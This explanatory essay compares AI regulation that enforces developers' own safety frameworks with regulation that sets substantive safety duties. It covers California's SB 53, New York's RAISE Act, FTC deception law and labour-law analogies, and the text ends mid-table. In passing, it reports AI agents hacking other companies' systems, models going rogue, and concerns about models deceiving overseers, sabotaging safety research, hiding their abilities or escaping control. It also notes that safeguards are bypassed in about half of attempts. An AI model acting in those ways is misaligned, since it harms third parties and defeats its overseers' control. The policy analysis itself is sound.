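# Registering AI developers' safety commitments or setting their safety duties: two designs for an AI regulator

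## What a safety framework is and what a regulator could do with it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions in biology and work through long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, US bills usually define frontier developers by the amount of computation used to train a model, together with the cost of that computation or the company's revenue. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate a model below it that poses a systemic risk.

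Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a written account of the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and the safeguards it then applies. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A government that wants to control the risks of frontier AI can put these documents on a public register and punish any company that departs from its own framework, or it can decide for itself what safety requires and enforce that.

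### What frameworks contain

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) write in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the main purpose of a safety framework is to keep the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI "to an acceptable level". These are mostly catastrophic risks, such as chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. Somebody has to decide what "acceptable" means, and much of the argument over regulation is about that decision.

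*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, identifies nine elements that recur across twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a planned release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, so that a weak test does not make a dangerous model look harmless.

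Most frameworks are built around what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call "if-then commitments", in which the developer commits to take a stated step if a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, had a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reached it if it could help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat, and the help went meaningfully beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), such a model had to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it was released. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

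Other companies set different thresholds for related dangers, each using its own measure. Anthropic's policy of the same period asked whether a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Google DeepMind's threshold was based on the additional harm, at severe scale, expected from actors with low to medium resources.

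### How frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. OpenAI first published its own in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Governments took up the idea in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all sixteen. Four more companies joined later.

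Each signatory agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, though, and the companies choose the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They may also revise their approach if they explain the change publicly.

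Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and more than half of those frameworks dated from that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Lawmakers have since built on these frameworks. CSIS compared nine instruments up to June 2026, including six American state bills and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and found that every one contained a duty or promise to adopt and publish a framework.

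### Compliance and adequacy

An outsider can review a developer's framework for compliance or for adequacy. A compliance review checks whether the developer did what it promised in the framework, while an adequacy review checks whether following the framework would keep risk acceptable. Homewood and colleagues separate the two and study only compliance. The last paragraph of the Seoul text contains the same distinction. In it, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the adequacy of a framework and the company's adherence to it.

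A company can pass a review of its framework's quality but fail a review of its compliance if it writes an excellent framework and ignores it. The reverse can happen if it fully complies with a weak one.

The two reviews also need different people. A reviewer checking compliance needs the text, the company's internal records, interviews with staff and sometimes access to the code. Homewood and colleagues think a large accounting firm could do a minimal compliance review, and would add a firm that specialises in testing AI models for a more ambitious one. A reviewer assessing adequacy has to judge how dangerous the model is, how well the safeguards hold and how much risk the public should bear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, noted the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk.

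Checking compliance also takes judgement. Homewood and colleagues say the reviewer can either apply the framework as written or first translate it into specific, checkable controls or processes. Where the company's wording is vague, a reviewer who translates it has to decide what the company meant, which involves some judgement of the framework's content.

At present developers mostly judge for themselves whether their safety frameworks are adequate and whether they comply with them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At each stage OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient. Its own employees make this judgement, under a committee of its foundation's board. Outside checks on compliance are also limited, which Bengio and colleagues attribute to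 the newness of the frameworks, the scarcity of public information and the lack of a standard audit.

### The two designs in pure form

In the registration model, the developer writes or negotiates its safety commitments, and the regulator files, publishes and enforces them. A substantive safety duty is a legal obligation that binds a developer whatever its own framework says, and the legislature or regulator decides what the duty requires. The two designs differ on four questions.

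| | Registration model | Substantive safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content? | The developer, alone or in negotiation with someone else | The legislature or the regulator |
| Who may reject it? | Nobody, on the merits; the registrar can only send back an incomplete filing | The developer cannot reject the duty; the regulator can reject the developer's framework as a way of meeting it |
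| Who may change it? | The developer (with the other party, if there was a negotiation), by filing a new version | The legislature or the regulator |
| What counts as a breach? | Departing from the registered text | Failing the duty, even if the developer followed its own framework throughout |

Developers can change their safety frameworks, and they do. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would handle the risk of AI-driven persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole document while its models approached or crossed thresholds in it, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. OpenAI described the accompanying safety measures as a tightening, and that may well be right, but in the pure registration model the registrar would have to accept a looser version on the same terms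 as a stricter one. The register would still be useful because it would record which commitments were in force on the day of a release and let anyone see the ones they replaced.

### The steps between them

A state can choose a design between these two forms. The options range roughly from a voluntary document to a duty that overrides it, and each step toward that duty requires more of public authority.

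1. Developers publish their frameworks. Outsiders can then compare promises with conduct and complain about any gap. The Seoul commitments stop here.

2. A public body registers the frameworks. It keeps an official, dated copy, so that no company can quietly edit its promises, but it does not police conduct. China's registration rule for generative AI is a different thing in spite of the name. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain, certain providers there must register their models, and must pass a security assessment against criteria that the state wrote.

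3. The regulator enforces each framework as written. A broken promise now brings a penalty, as under California's SB 53, where *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the maximum as $1 million per violation.

4. The regulator enforces frameworks above a floor, a minimum set by public authority below which no registered commitment may fall. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act, has requirements of this kind. A signatory's risk tiers must be measurable, for instance, and at least one tier must lie beyond anything the model has yet reached.

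5. The regulator imposes a duty whatever the framework contains. The framework becomes evidence of how the company means to comply. It is no defence if the result is unsafe.

Up to the third step, no official has to judge whether a promise is good enough. Setting a floor requires that judgement, but officials only have to judge a text, and the authority can set the minimum once for all companies. A regulator that enforces a safety duty also has to assess a particular model and the danger that remains when people use it.

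### One clause under both designs

Suppose a developer's framework contains this clause: "If tests show the model materially helps a novice make a known biological weapon, we apply safeguards A and B before release." The clause is invented but close to OpenAI's "High" threshold. Safeguard A is a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and safeguard B is a system that watches for suspicious accounts and closes them. The tests show that the model does provide this help, so the developer switches on A and B and prepares to release the model.

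The registrar checks whether the developer applied A and B. Its inspectors might check that the filter covers every route by which customers reach the model, and that somebody reads the monitoring system's alerts. If so, the inquiry ends. The duty-setting regulator has to judge whether the risk left after A and B is acceptable, so it needs to know how often the filter fails, how long a suspicious account stays open, and what a novice could do with the answers that get through.

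If the filter holds up well, the model is released under either regulator. But suppose that a week before release, outside testers find a wording that gets past the filter nearly every time, and that a user can extract the whole recipe before the monitoring system reacts. This is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues reported in their November 2025 update that sophisticated attackers could still get around safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The developer has kept its promise in full, so the registrar finds no breach and has no ground for delaying the release. The duty-setting regulator finds that the remaining risk is too high, so releasing the model would put the developer in breach even though A and B are both running.

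The two regulators can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the developer leaves out B and instead offers the model only to laboratories whose identity and purpose it has checked. The remaining risk may well be lower than it would have been with A and B and a public release, and if so, the duty-setting regulator would be satisfied. The registrar would still find a breach, unless the developer had amended the clause first. Registration is therefore the stricter design about which measures a developer takes, though it sets no requirement for how much risk remains.

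The words "if tests show" create a further difficulty. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not *rule out* that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A finding of that sort about biological weapons would not trigger the invented clause, which requires tests to show the danger. In the registration model, the registrar is bound by the wording the developer chose, whereas a regulator enforcing a duty can ask about the risk however the developer phrased its trigger.

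Real clauses are messier than this one, and some blur the line between the two designs. OpenAI promised in 2025 to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A registrar that had to enforce those words as written could judge for itself whether the remaining risk was small enough, which would amount to an adequacy review, or it could defer to OpenAI's judgement, which would leave it little to enforce.

The dispute is over which kind of regulator a state should build. The developer usually knows its model better than any official does, and testing methods change quickly, which is a reason to let the developer write the commitments and have the state enforce them. The filter that fails a week before release is a reason not to. But a regulator that decides what is safe needs expertise and information held largely inside the companies, and there is a strong incentive to lobby over its decisions. A registrar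 makes fewer decisions worth lobbying over, but the industry wrote the text it enforces. It is unclear which regulator could act more independently of the firms it regulates and of the government of the day.

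## Laws that hold a developer to its own framework

California and New York have each passed a law that lets the state fine a frontier developer for not following its own safety framework. Neither state decides how much safety the developer must promise, so both laws are close to the registration model, though neither creates a public register of frameworks. Where no such law applies, the federal government can sometimes treat breaking a safety promise as deceiving consumers.

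### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which would have set a safety duty itself. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

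Only large developers must have a framework. A well-funded company with little revenue could therefore train a model as capable as any on the market without having to publish one. It would still have to publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state, but the act sets no fine for neglecting either duty, because the penalty clause, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies only to large developers.

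A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten matters:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing against them;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those tests;
4. reviewing whether the safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
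5. bringing in third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens;
10. managing the risks of its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The list covers only catastrophic risk, which the legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The list does not include conditions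 for halting development or release, or a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. METR found both in many existing frameworks, but a company could delete them and still cover all ten matters on the list.

The words "comply with" make the company's own framework legally binding. A large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that can incur it. The legislature did not specify how to count violations, so a release without a promised safeguard might be one violation or several.

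Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and may change them at any time. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but no official decides whether the justification is good enough. As written, the law could allow a developer to loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser version and publish the change four weeks later, though a court might hold the developer to the version that was on its website on the day of release.

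SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk from their models. For large developers, the ban also covers public statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This exemption does not apply to the separate violation of failing to follow the framework.

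The act creates no inspectorate and requires no outside audit, so enforcement depends heavily on what companies and their staff disclose. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

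### Whether California can reject a weak framework

Under SB 53, companies publish their frameworks on their own websites. They do not have to file them, and no official has the power to approve or reject them. The Attorney General can sue a company that publishes no framework or leaves out one of the ten matters, because it has then failed to publish a "compliant document". The case is much harder to make against a company whose framework covers all ten matters badly. If a company wrote that it would apply "such safeguards as the chief executive considers appropriate", the Attorney General could argue that this is too empty to describe an approach. But a slightly fuller sentence would defeat that argument without making the model any safer.

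The fourth matter on the list comes closest to an adequacy review, but the developer carries it out. The legislature wrote in the act's opening findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but that statement creates no duty. The state cannot use the act to stop a release, though it can seek a penalty afterwards.

### New York's RAISE Act

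New York's legislature originally went further and passed a bill that imposed a substantive safety duty. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that passed both houses in 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that version, in the earlier example of a filter that fails a week before release, New York could have treated the release as unlawful even though the developer had kept every promise in its framework.

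Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026. Its text, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the act's central article with one modelled on California's law and drops the prohibition. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, the maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

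Hochul's objection has some force against a ban on "unreasonable" risk, since a developer might learn only in court what counts as unreasonable. A framework avoids that problem because the developer writes the specifics, but it also lets the developer decide how specific to be.

As amended, the act requires the same frameworks and release reports as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. The ten matters a framework must cover are the same, but the wording differs slightly, because a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. That gives the New York Attorney General a somewhat better argument against a vague framework, but not against one that is detailed and weak.

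To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details or the model's ownership change, and must pay a share of the office's costs. The office publishes a list of companies that have filed and can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file.

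This register lists companies but not their safety commitments. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, including that developers submit their frameworks. One such rule could give New York the official collection of dated frameworks that California lacks, though requiring developers to submit frameworks would not give the office the power to reject them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
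|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Where the framework goes | Company's website | Company's website; the office may require a copy |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
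| Who sues over a broken framework | Attorney General only | Attorney General; private citizens gain no right to sue |
| Power to reject a weak framework | None | None |

### Broken promises as deception

A developer can also face legal action for breaking a promise where no law requires a framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the agency's three-part test for deception. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, the consumers must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the matter must be material to their decision.

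Suppose a developer publishes a promise to monitor accounts for suspicious activity, then sells its model without any monitoring. The promise is a representation that a reasonable customer would believe. It is harder to show that the promise was material, meaning that it was likely to affect a customer's decision to buy. A bank that fears a rogue AI agent on its network may well choose a supplier by its safeguards, but somebody buying help with spreadsheets probably does not care whether the developer watches for bioweapons research. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers. SB 53 is better suited to such promises because its ban on false statements does not require the state to show that a consumer relied on them.

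Deception law also has the weaknesses of registration. The FTC cannot use it to object that a developer promised too little or made no promise at all. It is also hard to accuse a company of misleading anyone if it announced a change of policy before acting on it. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order against the company, which faces penalties if it breaks the order.

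How vigorously the FTC uses this power depends partly on the administration. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to review past investigations and orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the FTC still pursues companies for false claims about what their AI products can do, but has cut back enforcement over the capabilities themselves. A case over a broken safety promise could fit within that policy.

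### The White House Accord

The FTC's power matters more since 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a one-page statement of voluntary commitments, which Trump described as "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company commits to:

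1. implement "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that any problems are fixed;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
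4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

In this compliance review, the company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor checks whether they do it. None of the four commitments contains a capability threshold or a condition for withholding a model, so the accord requires less on these points than the Seoul commitments of 2024. Microsoft and Amazon both signed in Seoul. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

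The accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. According to the National Law Review, it also sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, prescribes no testing methods and does not require anyone to publish the audits. A company can choose and pay its own auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and wrote that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

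The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees an advantage in this arrangement: companies keep their flexibility, and because their promises are public, the FTC may be able to punish a company that breaks them. But Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called big tech's self-regulation efforts "a proven failure" in an interview reported in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), and called on Congress to help regulate AI.

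Cato's argument works for some of the commitments. The signatories declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and whether a company has a board committee or an external auditor is a matter of fact. If a company had neither a year later and still advertised its adherence to the accord, the FTC would have a fairly simple case, provided it could show that customers cared. The commitment to "robust" controls would be harder to enforce this way. Cato itself asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It also worries that the executive has too much latitude to punish companies because nothing limits the government's role.

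On one reading, the promise about hacking is the most demanding part of the accord. If companies must "ensure" that their models do not access systems in unintended ways, any such intrusion is a breach, however good the controls were. A company would presumably answer that the sentence only states the purpose of the controls. The difference matters in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

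The FTC is investigating several leading AI developers for possibly unfair or deceptive practices after security breaches by autonomous AI agents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (30 October 2026). The law firm expects the agency to demand documents and executives' testimony. The investigation may show how far the FTC will take deception law in this field, but it concerns the companies' conduct generally and does not test the accord.

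### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over how to read a framework had already begun in California about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

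Under the framework, OpenAI may not release such a model without safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes several that the company applied. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and set up automated monitors that send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. It also offered the model's more advanced capabilities through a trusted-access programme. These measures mainly protect against people who misuse the model.

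The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under the framework a "High" rating for cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, so the group alleged that the company had broken SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model. In that report, it had explained that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help.

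The dispute is therefore about whether a high cyber rating is enough or the model must also have long-range autonomy and, if so, whether GPT-5.3-Codex had it. OpenAI's description of a model that takes on "long-running tasks" does little to settle the second question, since a task can run for hours and still depend on human direction. No court had ruled on either question when Fortune reported the allegation. The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself because SB 53 leaves that decision to the Attorney General.

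The allegation could lead to separate claims that OpenAI misled the public about its compliance and that it failed to follow its framework. The ban on misleading the public exempts a statement of compliance if OpenAI believed it in good faith and on a reasonable reading of the framework. The second claim has no such exemption, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. The court would not have to decide whether the release was dangerous, whereas a regulator enforcing a safety duty would.

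### Who benefits from an ambiguous promise

Ambiguity in a framework favours the developer that wrote it. The developer is the first to apply an ambiguous clause, before release, and needs nobody's agreement to its reading. If somebody objects, the developer can say what it meant, and outsiders have little evidence to contradict it. In a lawsuit the state would have to prove the violation, so the developer would probably win if both readings were equally plausible.

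The developer can also clarify its text later. OpenAI's explanation appeared in the safety report for the model in dispute. OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days only if the explanation changed what the framework required, rather than clarifying what it had always meant. The strength of the rule on changes therefore depends on how the original text is read.

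A similar argument arose in July 2026, after OpenAI models went rogue. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" a model in internal use had met the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards before it continues development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported Calvin's view. Outsiders could argue this publicly, but OpenAI held the test results and decided which level applied.

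The contract-law rule of *contra proferentem* (Latin for "against the one who puts it forward") would reverse the advantage. When a court cannot otherwise resolve an ambiguity, it reads the words against the party that wrote them. Courts often use the rule against insurers, whose customers have no say in the wording of a policy. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project's reading would prevail if it was reasonable, even if OpenAI's was equally reasonable.

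A California court might not apply the rule. A framework states a company's own policy, so there is no other contracting party to protect, and courts tend to be cautious about imposing penalties for breaking unclear requirements. That caution is less persuasive when the defendant wrote the requirements. The legislature also directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which could support a protective reading of the duty to comply, although that instruction concerns the act and does not mention frameworks.

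Lawmakers could settle the matter by requiring a developer to follow the more protective of two reasonable readings of its framework until it publishes an amendment. A clarification would then apply only to later releases. However, it would sometimes be unclear which reading is more protective, as when one leads to closer monitoring and the other to fewer customers, and a developer might respond to the rule by promising less. A regulator could instead give a binding interpretation before release, but it would then be deciding part of the content itself. When a court interprets a negotiated agreement, it can also ask what the other side understood the words to mean when it accepted them. That evidence doesn't exist for a framework that a company wrote alone, because no other party agreed to the wording.

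## How labour law registers collective agreements

A collective agreement is a written settlement of pay, hours and other working conditions between one or more employers and a group of workers, usually represented by a union. In many countries it has the force of law, although officials do not write it, and it can bind people who never signed it. SB 53 also gives legal force to a private text, but the developer alone writes a safety framework. Legislators have had more than a century to work out what the state should do with a signed collective agreement, and whether it should step in when the two sides cannot agree.

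### Filing and arbitration in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's Liberal government took office soon after a large maritime strike in 1890 and was anxious to avoid another. According to *The Industrial Conciliation and Arbitration Act*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, the government believed that unions would need drastic action less if they could negotiate with employers on a more equal basis. Its *Industrial Conciliation and Arbitration Act 1894* (New Zealand Legislation) allowed any society of seven or more people that existed to further the interests of workers or employers in an industry to register as an "industrial union". Registered unions could sign industrial agreements lasting up to three years.

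The parties filed a copy of the agreement at the Supreme Court office within 30 days and paid a fee of five shillings. No official checked whether the wages were fair. The agreement bound everyone who signed it and every member of a union that signed it, including people who joined later. A breach carried a penalty of up to £500 unless the agreement set a different limit, and the parties could define what counted as a breach.

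This is very close to the pure registration model, except that neither side could change the text alone. To vary it, the same parties had to make a new agreement, which could not take away the benefits of anyone who was a party only to the old one.

Either side could take a dispute to a local conciliation board. Employers' unions and workers' unions each elected half the board, and the members then chose an impartial chair. Once a dispute was referred, strikes and lockouts over it were unlawful until the decision. If the board failed to settle the dispute, either side could send it to the Court of Arbitration, which had a Supreme Court judge as president, one member nominated by the workers' associations and one by the employers'. The court decided by majority, so the judge had the deciding vote when the nominees disagreed. The court's decision, called an award, could bind the parties for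 up to two years, and no other court could review it.

Australia passed a similar law for disputes that crossed state borders (Federal Register of Legislation, 1904, as first enacted). Unions and employers could file an industrial agreement with a registrar, who investigated it only if an interested person asked, and only to check that the parties had properly made and signed it. If they settled a dispute already before the federal arbitration court, the court's president certified the terms, which, once filed, had the same effect as an award unless the court ordered otherwise. If they did not settle within a reasonable time, the court had to decide the dispute itself.

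The 1904 act went further than New Zealand's in two ways. It let the court declare a term a "common rule" for a whole industry, after public notice and a hearing, and vary existing agreements to conform. It also let the registrar, any union affected by a breach of an agreement, and any affected union member sue for a penalty, whereas SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General.

New Zealand later adopted a form of extension, which makes a negotiated agreement binding on firms that did not sign it. Under the 1894 act, an outside employer could join an agreement voluntarily. By 1925 the court could, on application, impose an agreement on every employer in a district. The application form in the New Zealand Gazette's *Industrial Conciliation and Arbitration Forms* gives as the ground that the agreement already bound the employers of a majority of the industry's workers there.

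### Extension in Germany

German unions make collective agreements with single employers or with employers' associations. The federal labour ministry and the states keep public registers of these agreements, according to the government's Bundesportal. *The declaration of general applicability of collective agreements is an exceptional instrument*, a page by the national employers' confederation BDA, puts the number in force at around 78,000.

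An ordinary agreement covers only the employers and workers who are parties to it or belong to an organisation that is. A firm outside the agreement can therefore pay less and undercut the firms inside it. Section 5 of the Collective Agreements Act, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, allows the labour ministry to prevent this by declaring an agreement generally binding. The conditions are:

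1. Both parties to the agreement apply for the extension together.
2. A committee of three representatives of the national employers' organisations and three of the national union organisations consents.
3. Extension appears necessary in the public interest. This is normally so if the agreement has become predominantly important for working conditions in its field, or if the effectiveness of collectively agreed standards needs protection against the results of harmful economic developments.
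4. The employers and workers who would be affected, interested unions and employers' associations, and the labour authorities of the states concerned have had a chance to comment in writing and at a public hearing. If a state authority objects, the ministry needs the consent of the whole federal government.

After the declaration, the agreement's rules bind every employer and worker within its scope. The extension ends when the agreement does, and the ministry can end it earlier with the committee's consent. Under a separate provision, the ministry may extend an agreement that sets up a joint fund, for example for holiday pay or training, to keep the fund working. An employer must then follow that agreement even if it is already bound by another one.

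Section 5 does not let the ministry write terms of its own. The committee further limits the ministry's power, because either group of representatives can block an extension by voting no, as the labour lawyer Däubler (2012) pointed out. So employers in one industry can join their union in asking for an extension and still fail because the national employers' organisations oppose it.

When Däubler wrote, extension also required employers already bound by the agreement to employ at least half of the workers within its scope. Today's section 5 has no such threshold. According to JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute, Germany changed the rules under Angela Merkel's third government after a growing number of agreements failed to meet the requirements. The BDA says extension is still the exception. The confederation has an interest in keeping it that way, but the conditions do make extension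 hard to obtain.

### Approval in Australia today

Australia now examines the content of agreements before they take effect. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, sets minimum pay and conditions for each industry or occupation. These minimums are still called awards, although they no longer have to arise from a particular dispute. An employer and its workers can replace most of an award with an enterprise agreement if the Commission approves it. A union may bargain for the workers, but the workers themselves vote on the agreement, and some agreements involve no union.

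The first test is whether the workers genuinely agreed. *Secure Jobs, Better Pay Review* (Bray and Preston, 2025), an official review of recent reforms, sets out what the Commission considers. Employers should tell workers that bargaining has begun and that they have a right to a representative, explain the terms, and give workers reasonable time to consider them, which the Commission puts at seven full days or more. The workers who vote must also have a sufficient interest in the terms and be sufficiently representative of everyone the agreement will cover.

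Parliament added the requirements about voters in 2022 because some employers had been making agreements with very few employees. The Mining and Energy Union told the review that coal companies commonly made agreements with a few selected employees, who had separate guarantees of better pay and so had no stake in the terms. Employers' groups replied that a small vote can be innocent, since a construction project may have only its first few workers when the company needs an agreement. One of the groups accepted that some sectors may have abused the practice.

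In June 2024 a single member of the Commission approved such an agreement. The employer, Sublime Infrastructure, had deliberately confined the vote to two employees, although the agreement would apply to a wider group. The manufacturing workers' union appealed, and in November a full bench found that the two had too little interest in the terms and did not represent the others. The Commission might never have corrected its mistake if the union had not complained.

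The second test, which Australians call the BOOT, is whether workers would be better off overall under the agreement than under the award. The Commission weighs gains and losses together, so an employer can cut one benefit if it offers enough of another. But each worker covered by the award must be better off overall. The Commission must also consider workers the employer can reasonably be expected to hire, and give primary consideration to any view about the test that both sides share.

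### A wage example

Suppose an award sets a minimum of $25 an hour on weekdays and $40 on Sundays. A shop proposes an agreement that pays $28 an hour every day, with no other changes. The figures are invented.

| Worker | Weekly hours | Pay under the award | Pay under the agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday worker | 38 on weekdays | $950 | $1,064 | +$114 |
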